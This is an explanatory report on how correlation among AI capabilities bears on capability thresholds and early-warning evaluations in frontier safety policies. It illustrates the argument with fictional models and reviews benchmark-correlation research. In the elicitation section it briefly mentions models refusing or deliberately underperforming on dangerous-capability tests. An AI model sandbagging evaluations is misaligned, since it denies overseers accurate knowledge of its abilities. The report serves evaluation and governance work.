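# How correlation among AI capabilities affects early warning and threshold-based evaluation

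## Capability thresholds, early warnings and three meanings of correlation

AI models that do well on one kind of task usually do well on others, and a new model tends to improve on its predecessor at many tasks at once. In statistical terms, the capabilities are correlated, so knowing a model's level on one helps to predict its level on another. This matters to safety policy because many developers, and now some laws, tie precautions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a decision, such as whether to release the model. Most thresholds concern a few dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. If these abilities improve together with general ability, general progress gives some warning of dangerous progress, but models may also reach several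 thresholds within a few months.

The approach dates from September 2023, when Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy of this kind and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general idea. METR, an evaluation organisation, had been developing the idea under its earlier name, ARC Evals. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had been published by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 now call for thresholds as well.

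### From a threat model to a safeguard

Suppose a developer is training a model called Cedar. (Both are fictional, as are all the scores below.) Before training ends, the developer's staff and some outside biologists write a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and which of those steps are hard today. Theirs concerns a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological agent but lacks the expertise. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, reports that companies have largely converged on this case, which it calls "non-expert uplift". Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's success at a task compared with other available help, such as a search engine or a textbook.

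The capability threshold follows from the threat model. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* derives it by identifying the main paths by which a model could cause harm, then finding the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. For Cedar, the threshold is the ability to raise the novice's chance of success substantially. Developers could instead set thresholds at an amount of computing power or an estimated probability of harm, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that capability thresholds are the most common type. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that some practitioners include the matching safeguards in the threshold, while others mean the ability alone. This report uses the narrower sense because a test can measure an ability but not a combination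 of ability and safeguards.

Even the ability is hard to measure. A fully faithful test of Cedar would have novices try to make a pathogen. Developers therefore rely heavily on proxy tests in their dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause, or help cause, severe harm in a domain such as biology, cyberattack or automated AI research. A proxy test is an easier or cheaper test that evaluators use to estimate a capability they cannot readily measure directly. Cedar's developer uses a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems, scored from 0 to 100.

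The biologists estimate that a model at the capability threshold would score about 85. The developer sets its early-warning threshold at 70, low enough that it can treat any model scoring below that as short of the capability threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, asks companies to publish both a best estimate of how a model at the capability threshold would score and a lower score beneath which the company is confident that a model has not reached that threshold.

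The 15 points between the early-warning threshold and the capability threshold are the safety buffer, which should cover progress between two rounds of testing. Cedar's developer tests every six months, and its models have never gained more than 15 points from one round to the next. A model that scores 69 today should therefore score at most 84 at the next round, just short of the 85 that marks the capability threshold. Google's version 1.0 applied the same reasoning in different units. Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a combined measure of model size, data, computing power and better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned warning tests that it was confident a model would pass while still at least one such interval away from the capability threshold.

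A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one. This effort, called elicitation, uses prompts, tools or further training to make a model show its full ability in a test. Under METR's template, elicitation should match what a malicious actor with the model's full weights and code might attempt, which can include retraining the model on harmful tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) adds that evaluators should check whether the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed before attributing a low score to a lack of ability.

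Cedar scores 74, so the developer looks more closely. The Frontier Model Forum describes how this often goes. Automated benchmarks take a few days, and tests of particular bottlenecks, such as laboratory technique, take a few days to a couple of weeks. If Cedar seems able to remove every bottleneck the biologists can name, the developer may run a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the model. Meanwhile, the developer prepares the safeguards that crossing the threshold would trigger: filters on requests about weapons, monitoring of accounts, and better protection of the model's weights, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the other safeguards. If the safeguards are late, Google's version 1.0 provided for putting further development or deployment on hold, or for running more precise tests to make sure the model stayed below the threshold.

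Lead time is the time between a warning and the crossing of the capability threshold it warns of. Cedar's predecessor scored 40 two years earlier, so the company's models have gained about 17 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 11 points give the developer a lead time of about eight months, or four if progress doubles in speed. The developer could get more time by lowering the early-warning threshold to 50, but it would then get warnings about models that are far from dangerous. METR acknowledged this trade-off in 2023, when it wrote that nobody could be sure of finding measures that reliably catch early signs without constant false alarms.

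### Three meanings of correlation

Cedar's developer also tests for cyberattack skills. That test has its own threat model but, for simplicity, uses the same two scores, 70 for the early warning and 85 for the estimated capability threshold. Alder and Birch are older models from the same developer, and Dogwood is from a competitor.

| Model | Year | Biology test | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2023 | 20 | 14 |
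| Birch | 2024 | 40 | 38 |
| Cedar | 2026 | 74 | 62 |
| Dogwood | 2026 | 66 | 74 |

Cross-model correlation is the degree to which models that score higher on one test also score higher on another. It is usually measured by a coefficient that runs from −1 (the better a model does on one test, the worse it does on the other) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (scores on one test predict scores on the other exactly). For these four models it is 0.95, mostly because of the gap between the two old models and the two new ones. Of the two 2026 models, Cedar scores 8 points higher than Dogwood in biology but 12 points lower in cyber, so Cedar sets off the biology warning but not the cyber warning, and Dogwood does the reverse.

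A shared trend is the rise of several capabilities over the same period, regardless of how models rank on them at any one moment. The table shows a strong one, with the best biology score rising from 20 to 40 to 74 and the best cyber score from 14 to 38 to 74. The trend alone doesn't show which of today's two leading models is better at biology. Cross-model correlation can also be high without a shared trend. If a company releases a small, a medium and a large model on the same day, the large one will probably score highest on every test. Studies that pool models from several years mix the two, so their coefficients, which are often high, don't measure cross-model correlation alone.

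Surprises are correlated when a new model that beats forecasts in one domain tends to beat them in others. Suppose forecasters in 2025 expected the best models of 2026 to score 60 in biology and 55 in cyber. Cedar then beat those forecasts by 14 and 7 points, and Dogwood beat them by 6 and 19. Two models are weak evidence, but if forecast errors in the two domains kept going in the same direction over many releases, the surprises would be correlated. A shared trend does not guarantee this. Biology and cyber scores could both rise by 20 points a year on average, as expected, while models that did unexpectedly well in biology were no more likely than others to do unexpectedly well in cyber. A developer can schedule its safeguards around a rise it foresees, but an unforeseen rise uses up the safety buffer, and if surprises are correlated, it uses up several buffers in the same round of testing.

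When scores on many tests correlate across models, one number can summarise much of a model's results. The general capability factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a similar scale. The research organisation Epoch AI builds it by fitting a single measure of general capability to scores on about forty benchmarks. A model's residual on a test is the part of its score that its general capability does not predict. Cedar averages 68 over the two tests and Dogwood 70, so a crude general scale would put them almost level. If that level predicts a biology score of 70 for both, Cedar's residual is +4 and Dogwood's is −4, which is enough to put them on opposite sides of the early-warning threshold.

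### Help and strain from a common cause

There are reasons to expect dangerous capabilities to share causes with ordinary ones. Google's version 1.0 treats biology, cyberattack and AI research as separate domains, but says that assessing any of them will involve cross-cutting abilities such as tool use and scientific understanding. In 2023, METR expected that an ability to help develop bioweapons would probably arrive alongside very beneficial abilities, for instance in medical research.

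To the extent that this is right, one test can provide evidence about many dangers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers compare new models on benchmarks that correlate strongly with performance across specialised fields, so that they can draw inferences about high-risk domains without testing each one exhaustively. Similarly, under METR's template, a developer can sometimes show that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that has already gone through the full tests. If an early version of Cedar's successor shows a jump in its score on a mathematics benchmark halfway through training, the developer has a reason to run the biology tests sooner than planned.

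The same common cause can produce many dangerous capabilities within a short time. Suppose the successor gains 25 points on both tests. It scores 99 in biology and 87 in cyber, and so passes the estimated level of both capability thresholds in a single release. Cedar's score of 74 gave warning of the biology crossing. But the cyber crossing came without warning, because Cedar's 62 was below the early-warning threshold and the 25-point gain exceeded the 15-point buffer. The developer now needs filters for biology, controls on who can use the cyber skills, and tighter security for the weights all at once, and the same staff may well have to provide them.

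The kind of correlation determines which of these effects a regime gets. An argument that one model is safe because it is no more capable than another depends on cross-model correlation, and it fails when the models' ranking reverses, as it does for Cedar and Dogwood. An unexpected jump in mathematics is a reason to worry about biology only if surprises in the two are correlated. A shared trend alone can lead models to cross several thresholds within a year or two.

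### Why correlated does not mean simultaneous

Two capabilities can correlate perfectly and still cross their thresholds at very different times. Suppose both scores start at 40 and rise by 20 points a year. If one threshold is 60 and the other is 90, the crossings come after one year and after two and a half. The correlation coefficient between the scores is 1, but the 18-month gap cannot be inferred from it, because the gap depends on the thresholds and the rate of increase. At 40 points a year, the gap would be nine months.

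Actual thresholds require very different levels of capability because the threat models behind them do. Google's version 1.0 set one threshold at significantly helping an amateur with known biological threats and another at fully automating AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The same general progress drives a model towards both thresholds, but that alone is no reason to expect it to reach them at the same time.

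The distance between passing a proxy test and causing harm also depends partly on conditions outside the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 blog post by Carter Musheno for CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains. The danger grows faster in cyber because the whole operation takes place on computers and because developers can easily check, and so train, skills such as coding. Biology needs materials and a laboratory. Musheno cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold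 for stronger ones. Still, the two findings show how a model can be well past a written proxy test while the harm that the test stands for remains some way off.

Residuals shift the dates further. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may perform alike on general assessments while improving in a narrow domain that matters for risk, which a general score will miss. Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, said in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* that the general trend of rapid improvement was predictable, but that it was very hard to predict when a model would acquire any specific skill, including dangerous ones.

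## How strongly benchmark scores move together

Public benchmark scores roughly show how closely individual skills follow the general trend that Amodei described. Most benchmarks test ordinary abilities such as mathematics, coding and scientific knowledge, and dangerous capabilities may behave differently. But developers and researchers have run these tests on hundreds of models, which is enough to check whether models that do well on one test also do well on the rest, and how much of the variation in scores a single scale can capture.

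### Agreement between pairs of benchmarks

A gain from 90% to 95% on one benchmark may take far more ability than a gain from 50% to 55% on another, so researchers often compare models' ranks rather than their raw scores. When no models tie, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models, d is the gap between a model's ranks on the two tests, and Σ means the sum over all models. Take the fictional Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood again. Alder comes last and Birch third on both tests, so d is 0 for both. Cedar is first in biology and second in cyber, and Dogwood is the other way round, so each adds 1 to the sum. That gives ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With only Cedar and Dogwood in the sample, ρ would be −1.

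Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for every pair in a set of benchmarks from its own database (it gives the number as both 15 and 17) and found a median of 0.73. When it grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch reverses these two figures at one point, but its remark that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them fits only this order.) A model's rank on one coding test is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test.

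Some of these correlations are based on very few models, since Epoch AI required only five in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, moving one from first place to last on one of the two benchmarks lowers ρ from 1 to 0, while the other four keep their order.

Other collections of scores also show mostly positive correlations, but their strength varies a lot. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found a mean correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks for 29 models, most of them from the GPT-3 generation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found a mean of 0.64 across 19 short reasoning tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.11, between a sports-knowledge task and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks that both involve looking up the attributes of listed objects. *The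 Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a mean of 0.82 across eight older benchmarks, with all 28 pairs positively correlated. But in a slightly different set, it found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge.

### Why a wide span of release dates raises correlations

Part of this variation comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. Its scores cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Opus 4.5 will beat GPT-2 XL on almost any test, so including pairs of models this far apart increases the agreement between benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench, by contrast, covers only models released since December 2024, which are similar enough in ability that two benchmarks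 may rank some of them differently.

Statisticians study the same effect in reverse, under the name of range restriction. Suppose that scores on two tests, X and Y, each have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 and that their correlation is r. The part of Y that X predicts has a variance of r², and the remaining scatter has a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only models that lie closer together, so that the standard deviation of X shrinks to a fraction u of its old value. The variance of the predictable part shrinks to r²u², but the scatter stays as large as before. The new correlation is

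r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 and half the spread (u = 0.5), the numerator is 0.365 and the denominator is √(0.467 + 0.133) = √0.600 ≈ 0.775, so the correlation falls to about 0.47. The share of the variance in one test that the other predicts is the square of the correlation, so it falls from 53% to 22%.

This calculation is only illustrative, because Epoch AI's figure is a rank correlation and the formula assumes a linear relationship with even scatter. The formula also treats the score on X as the measure of ability. If a hidden ability instead affects both scores equally and its spread halves, the correlation drops slightly further, to about 0.40.

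A correlation measured across a long span of releases is a reasonable guide to whether models will be better at nearly everything in two years. But if a developer wants to skip a biology test because a new model is no better at mathematics than last spring's model, the comparison covers a narrow range, where the correlation is probably well below 0.73.

### How much one dimension captures

Correlations between pairs do not show directly how far one number could stand in for a whole set of scores. Principal component analysis does. The analyst first standardises each benchmark by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a score z for each model. The first principal component is the weighted sum

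G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₖzₖ

with the weights v chosen to make G vary as much as possible between models, on condition that their squares add up to 1. Each of the k standardised scores has a variance of 1, so the total variance is k, and the component's share is the variance of G divided by k. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on.

When two tests have a correlation of r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + r)/2. The scores of the four fictional models have an ordinary correlation of 0.95, so one component captures 97.5% of their variance. If k tests all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. At a correlation of 0.73, the share is 87% for two tests, 78% for five and 76% for ten. The general factor will therefore appear larger in an analysis of a few benchmarks than in an analysis of many, even if the correlations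 are identical.

Chance also increases the first component's share of the variance. Researchers allow for this with parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random or shuffled scores and keeps only components larger than those that arise by chance. Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks. With no real correlation and unlimited data, the first component would account for 20% of the variance. In his shuffled data, it accounted for more than 41% in 5% of runs.

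Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to benchmarks created since 2023 and to models with at least eight scores each. The first component captures about half the variance. Its most heavily weighted benchmarks all have positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), so the component resembles an average of all the benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the data look tidier than they are.

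The second component was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude; the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI takes the component as weak evidence that developers are raising many separate abilities at once (a "contingent" pattern) rather than a single "deep" one.

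*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a stronger general factor in a larger sample, 156 models tested on ten widely used benchmarks. It used factor analysis, which, unlike principal component analysis, splits each score into a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Each benchmark's loading (its correlation with the factor) was above 0.76, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variation on every benchmark.

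But a general factor reflects only the tests used to compute it. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave up to ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle that involves completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that a skill outside the usual tests may not follow the factor at all.

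Krakauer reports the highest share of variance explained by the first component, at 90%. He used five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate science, and the 19 models that had a score on all of them. He puts the usual share in human intelligence testing at 40–60%.

He also measured how much of the 90% came from newer models being better. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores against release dates, which accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, and then analysed the residuals. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. With five tests, those shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.88 and 0.71, so most of the correlation in his data remains after removing the shared trend.

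Krakauer argues that the general factor has since weakened. It explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to companies moving away from a shared approach of building ever larger models, towards specialised training for code, new architectures and models that reason at length before answering. For the period after September 2024, he gives a figure of 64% and sees signs of a second component that separates models that reason well from those that recall well.

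The evidence for this decline is weak. The 64% comes from four models and four benchmarks, too few for a significance test, and Krakauer's parallel analysis does not confirm a second component in any period he could test. The drop from 92% to 77% may also have simpler causes. Krakauer says there is almost no time trend within a six-month period, but the first of his two periods lasted thirteen months, long enough for newer models to score clearly higher than older ones. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, so the later models were nearer the top of the tests and had less room to differ. Both would make the share fall between the periods even if companies had not changed their methods.

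### The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken all the same tests, so an analysis like Krakauer's has to leave most of them out. The ECI avoids this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula as

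expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, α is the benchmark's slope and e is about 2.718. This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point.

For example, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150 on WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. Epoch AI's figures for the two benchmarks are:

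| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Scores on two tests that depend on exactly the same ability can therefore rise at very different speeds. Scores on a proxy test with a steep curve may go from low to high within one generation of models, while scores on another test of the same ability barely change.

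The index uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near the floor or ceiling could come from models with a wide range of abilities. Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap.

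Fitting a single scale always yields a single number, whether or not ability is one-dimensional, so the test of the index is how well it predicts scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's abilities and say they chose it for simplicity. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The same scores were used to fit the scale, which makes them easier to predict.

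METR's time horizons provide a better check because they were not used to estimate ability. Ho and colleagues found that estimated ability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, against a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to capture something that single benchmarks measure less well. But both ability and time horizons rise steeply with release date, so part of the 85% reflects this shared trend.

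The prediction errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, Claude models did better than the scale predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. This fits the "Claudiness" component, although the two analyses use much of the same data. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for a few domains, including cyber.

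### Evidence for more than one dimension

Several analyses have found more than one factor, though they disagree about how many there are and what they represent. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), and which together explained 82% of the variance. The factors correlated only moderately with one another, between 0.22 and 0.51, and models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because its newest models date from January 2023 and, with 29 models for 27 tasks, the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly.

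Kearns suspected that a dominant general factor is often just a stand-in for model size, since larger models do better on most tests. When he removed the effect of size from scores on his 19 reasoning tasks, the mean rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Parallel analysis supported five factors before the adjustment and six after. In a conventional analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tasks. His preferred analysis includes model size and relates ability to score with a logistic curve instead of a straight line. In that analysis, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

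The curve seems to account for most of this result, though, because the split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns used the curve without including size. Whether a set of scores appears to have one main dimension or two can therefore depend on which curve shape the analyst chooses.

With newer models, the main obstacle is missing data. A September 2026 extension of the ECI replaces its single scale with four axes, roughly for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks done with tools, and older question-answering tests. Only about 6% of its pairs of test-takers and benchmarks have a score. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. To get one set, its developers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four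 runs out of ten placed some of the human groups and older models differently. The four axes predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did, which is evidence for more than one dimension. But the second assumption builds a shared trend into the model, so the extension is weak evidence of how far the four abilities rise independently.

Far more data exist for open models, which anyone can download and test. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed how more than 4,000 open models from a public leaderboard answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six structures and preferred one with a strong general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure scored 0.95 at predicting held-out answers, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

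The general factor rose steadily with model size, but most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed. The main exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. Instruction training was also associated with a large gain on the factor specific to following instructions and, less reliably, with a loss on the factor specific to solving mysteries and similar puzzles told as stories. Many models on the leaderboard are variants of a few originals. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for who had submitted each model, but the results may still not apply to the largest commercial systems.

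They also found that the top of the ranking was much less stable than the rest. When they ranked the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) found similar uncertainty. It fitted three factors to answers on individual questions and labelled them quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and resistance to common misconceptions. For each factor, it calculated the range of ranks that the five highest-scoring models could plausibly hold. Every range included first place, and many spanned dozens or even hundreds of positions.

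## Why capabilities rise together and what pulls them apart

A general factor summarises scores without explaining them. One model may beat another on forty benchmarks because it received more training, because the benchmarks require many of the same skills, or because practice on some tasks helped with the rest. Its developer may also have trained it separately for each kind of task. Some of the correlation among the scores may come from the tests themselves. Whether a new model's large gain in mathematics is a reason to worry about its skill in virology depends on why the two rose together in the past.

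### More training and shared skills

Developers begin by pre-training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. The collection includes chemistry papers, legal judgments and computer code, so more computing power or text usually improves the model's predictions on all of them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pre-training as giving models capabilities more or less indiscriminately. Models of different sizes therefore tend to differ on nearly every test. But size explains only part of the correlation, because Kearns's reasoning tasks remained correlated after he removed its effect.

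Tasks also have parts in common. Designing an experiment and breaking into a network both require a model to read instructions, plan and recover from its own errors. Suppose two tasks have four steps each, three of them shared, and a model completes any step 80% of the time. If every step must succeed, it completes each task 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. If its success rate on the shared steps rises to 90%, it completes each task 0.9³ × 0.8, or 58%, of the time, even though nobody has trained it on the fourth step of either.

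But if the model completes the step specific to one task only 10% of the time, the same improvement raises its success rate on that task from 5% to just 7%. A single missing skill can keep a model failing at a task while its other skills improve. Once the model also reaches 80% on that step, its success rate on the task rises from 7% to 58%.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea of shared skills. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on algorithmic tasks improved by 29% in algebra and 22% in geometry, although that training included no problems from either.

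A model may need some exposure to a new subject before it can apply a general skill there, though a small amount can be enough. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using models small enough (100 million parameters) that they could control all the training data. They pre-trained the models on arithmetic word problems of up to 20 steps in one setting, plus a varying share of two-step problems in a second setting. They then trained the models on long and short problems from both settings using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success when a model attempts a task. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, the models failed to carry the longer reasoning over to it. At 1% they succeeded, even on 20-step problems. These results are weak evidence about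 commercial systems, because the models were so small and were trained only on arithmetic.

### One ability or many budgets

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and a developer has to do unrelated work to improve each one. Capabilities still rise together in the contingent world because customers want models that do many things and developers pay to improve all of those abilities. Epoch AI finds precedents for both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models, trained on largely unselected web text, overtook specialised systems at many language tasks.

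A little algebra shows why scores alone cannot separate the two. Write a model's score on test i as S + Uᵢ, where S is common to all the tests and Uᵢ is specific to one test and independent of everything else. If every U has the same variance, the correlation between any two tests is

r = Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(U))

If S has a variance of 3 and U has a variance of 1, r is 0.75 in both a deep world and a contingent one. S is the underlying ability in a deep world, while in a contingent world it could be the size of the developer's training budget, spread evenly over every skill. The worlds differ in what happens when somebody intervenes. If the developer of the fictional Cedar spends more on mathematics alone, the biology score rises in a deep world but doesn't change in a contingent one.

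Developers can raise many abilities at once by training for each one. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with 3,000 examples from each of six domains. These models generally matched or beat models trained on a single domain, with little sign that the domains interfered with one another. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that developers of general-purpose agents increasingly train them across many environments or games instead of one. A model trained this way will do well on many benchmarks.

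The most direct way to tell the worlds apart is to train a model in one domain and test it in others, or to remove one domain from its training and see which other capabilities get worse. Epoch AI proposes another test: find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects a selection effect, since benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention.

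### How far training in one domain helps in others

Experiments with reinforcement learning come closest to the first kind of intervention. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain, and then tested every copy on all four domains. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

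| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

The maths column looks like a deep world, because any training helped. The logic column looks much more like a contingent one, because only training on logic problems brought the model close to a perfect score (98%), while the other copies ended between 26% and 33%. The science gains are less impressive than they seem, because the test, GPQA, has four options per question and guessing would score about 25%. The model began at around 10% and was still below 25% after training on maths or logic. At least some of that gain probably came from the model learning to give an answer in the expected form.

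Cheng and colleagues found a similar division in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Maths, coding and science improved after training on other domains, while logic, tables and predicting program output mostly required training in the same domain. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained mainly on maths scored about 1% on a set of logic-grid puzzles, while a model of the same size whose training included such puzzles scored 39%.

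Both groups offer the same explanation, that pre-training data contain much more maths and science than material from the other domains. On this view, reinforcement learning in one domain brings out knowledge the model already has in another. Some of Cheng and colleagues' results support this. On competition maths problems, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one when each had 64 attempts at every problem, so training had mostly made existing ability more reliable. But the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead at every number of attempts. If dangerous knowledge is in the pre-training data, unrelated training might bring it out in the same way, but none of these experiments tested that.

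Training on other domains helped with easier maths and coding tests but helped much less with competition maths and harder programming problems. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on difficult maths problems only, it scored 5.9 points higher on a competition maths test than after training on problems of mixed difficulty, but 9.2 points lower on an easy coding test.

Whether capabilities rise together depends on the training method as well as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 open models with strong maths scores and found that most had not improved comparably on other tasks. They then trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems. One copy used reinforcement learning, and the other used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions,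 in this case written by a larger model. The reinforcement learning copy scored 56% on a competition maths test, 41% on coding and 70% on following instructions. The fine-tuned copy scored 52%, 22% and 42%. Two models with similar maths scores can therefore perform very differently on other tasks, even if they started as the same model and trained on the same problems.

Smaller studies disagree on some details. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training helped with puzzles but often lowered coding scores, whereas Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning raised them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved maths almost as much as maths training did. But training that only checked whether an answer was correct soon stopped improving open-ended writing and conversation.

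Transfer looks weaker for agents, which act over many steps in an environment. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, including a web shop, a simulated household and a crafting game. The models gained 15 to 79 points in the environment they trained in and an average of about 3 points in the other four. The larger model's household score rose from 27% to 92% after training there, but its web shop score fell from 29 to 10 after training in a simple grid world. *Gym-V* (2026), which used visual tasks and games, traced its worst losses of this kind to models that learned a default strategy in one task and applied it where it was wrong.

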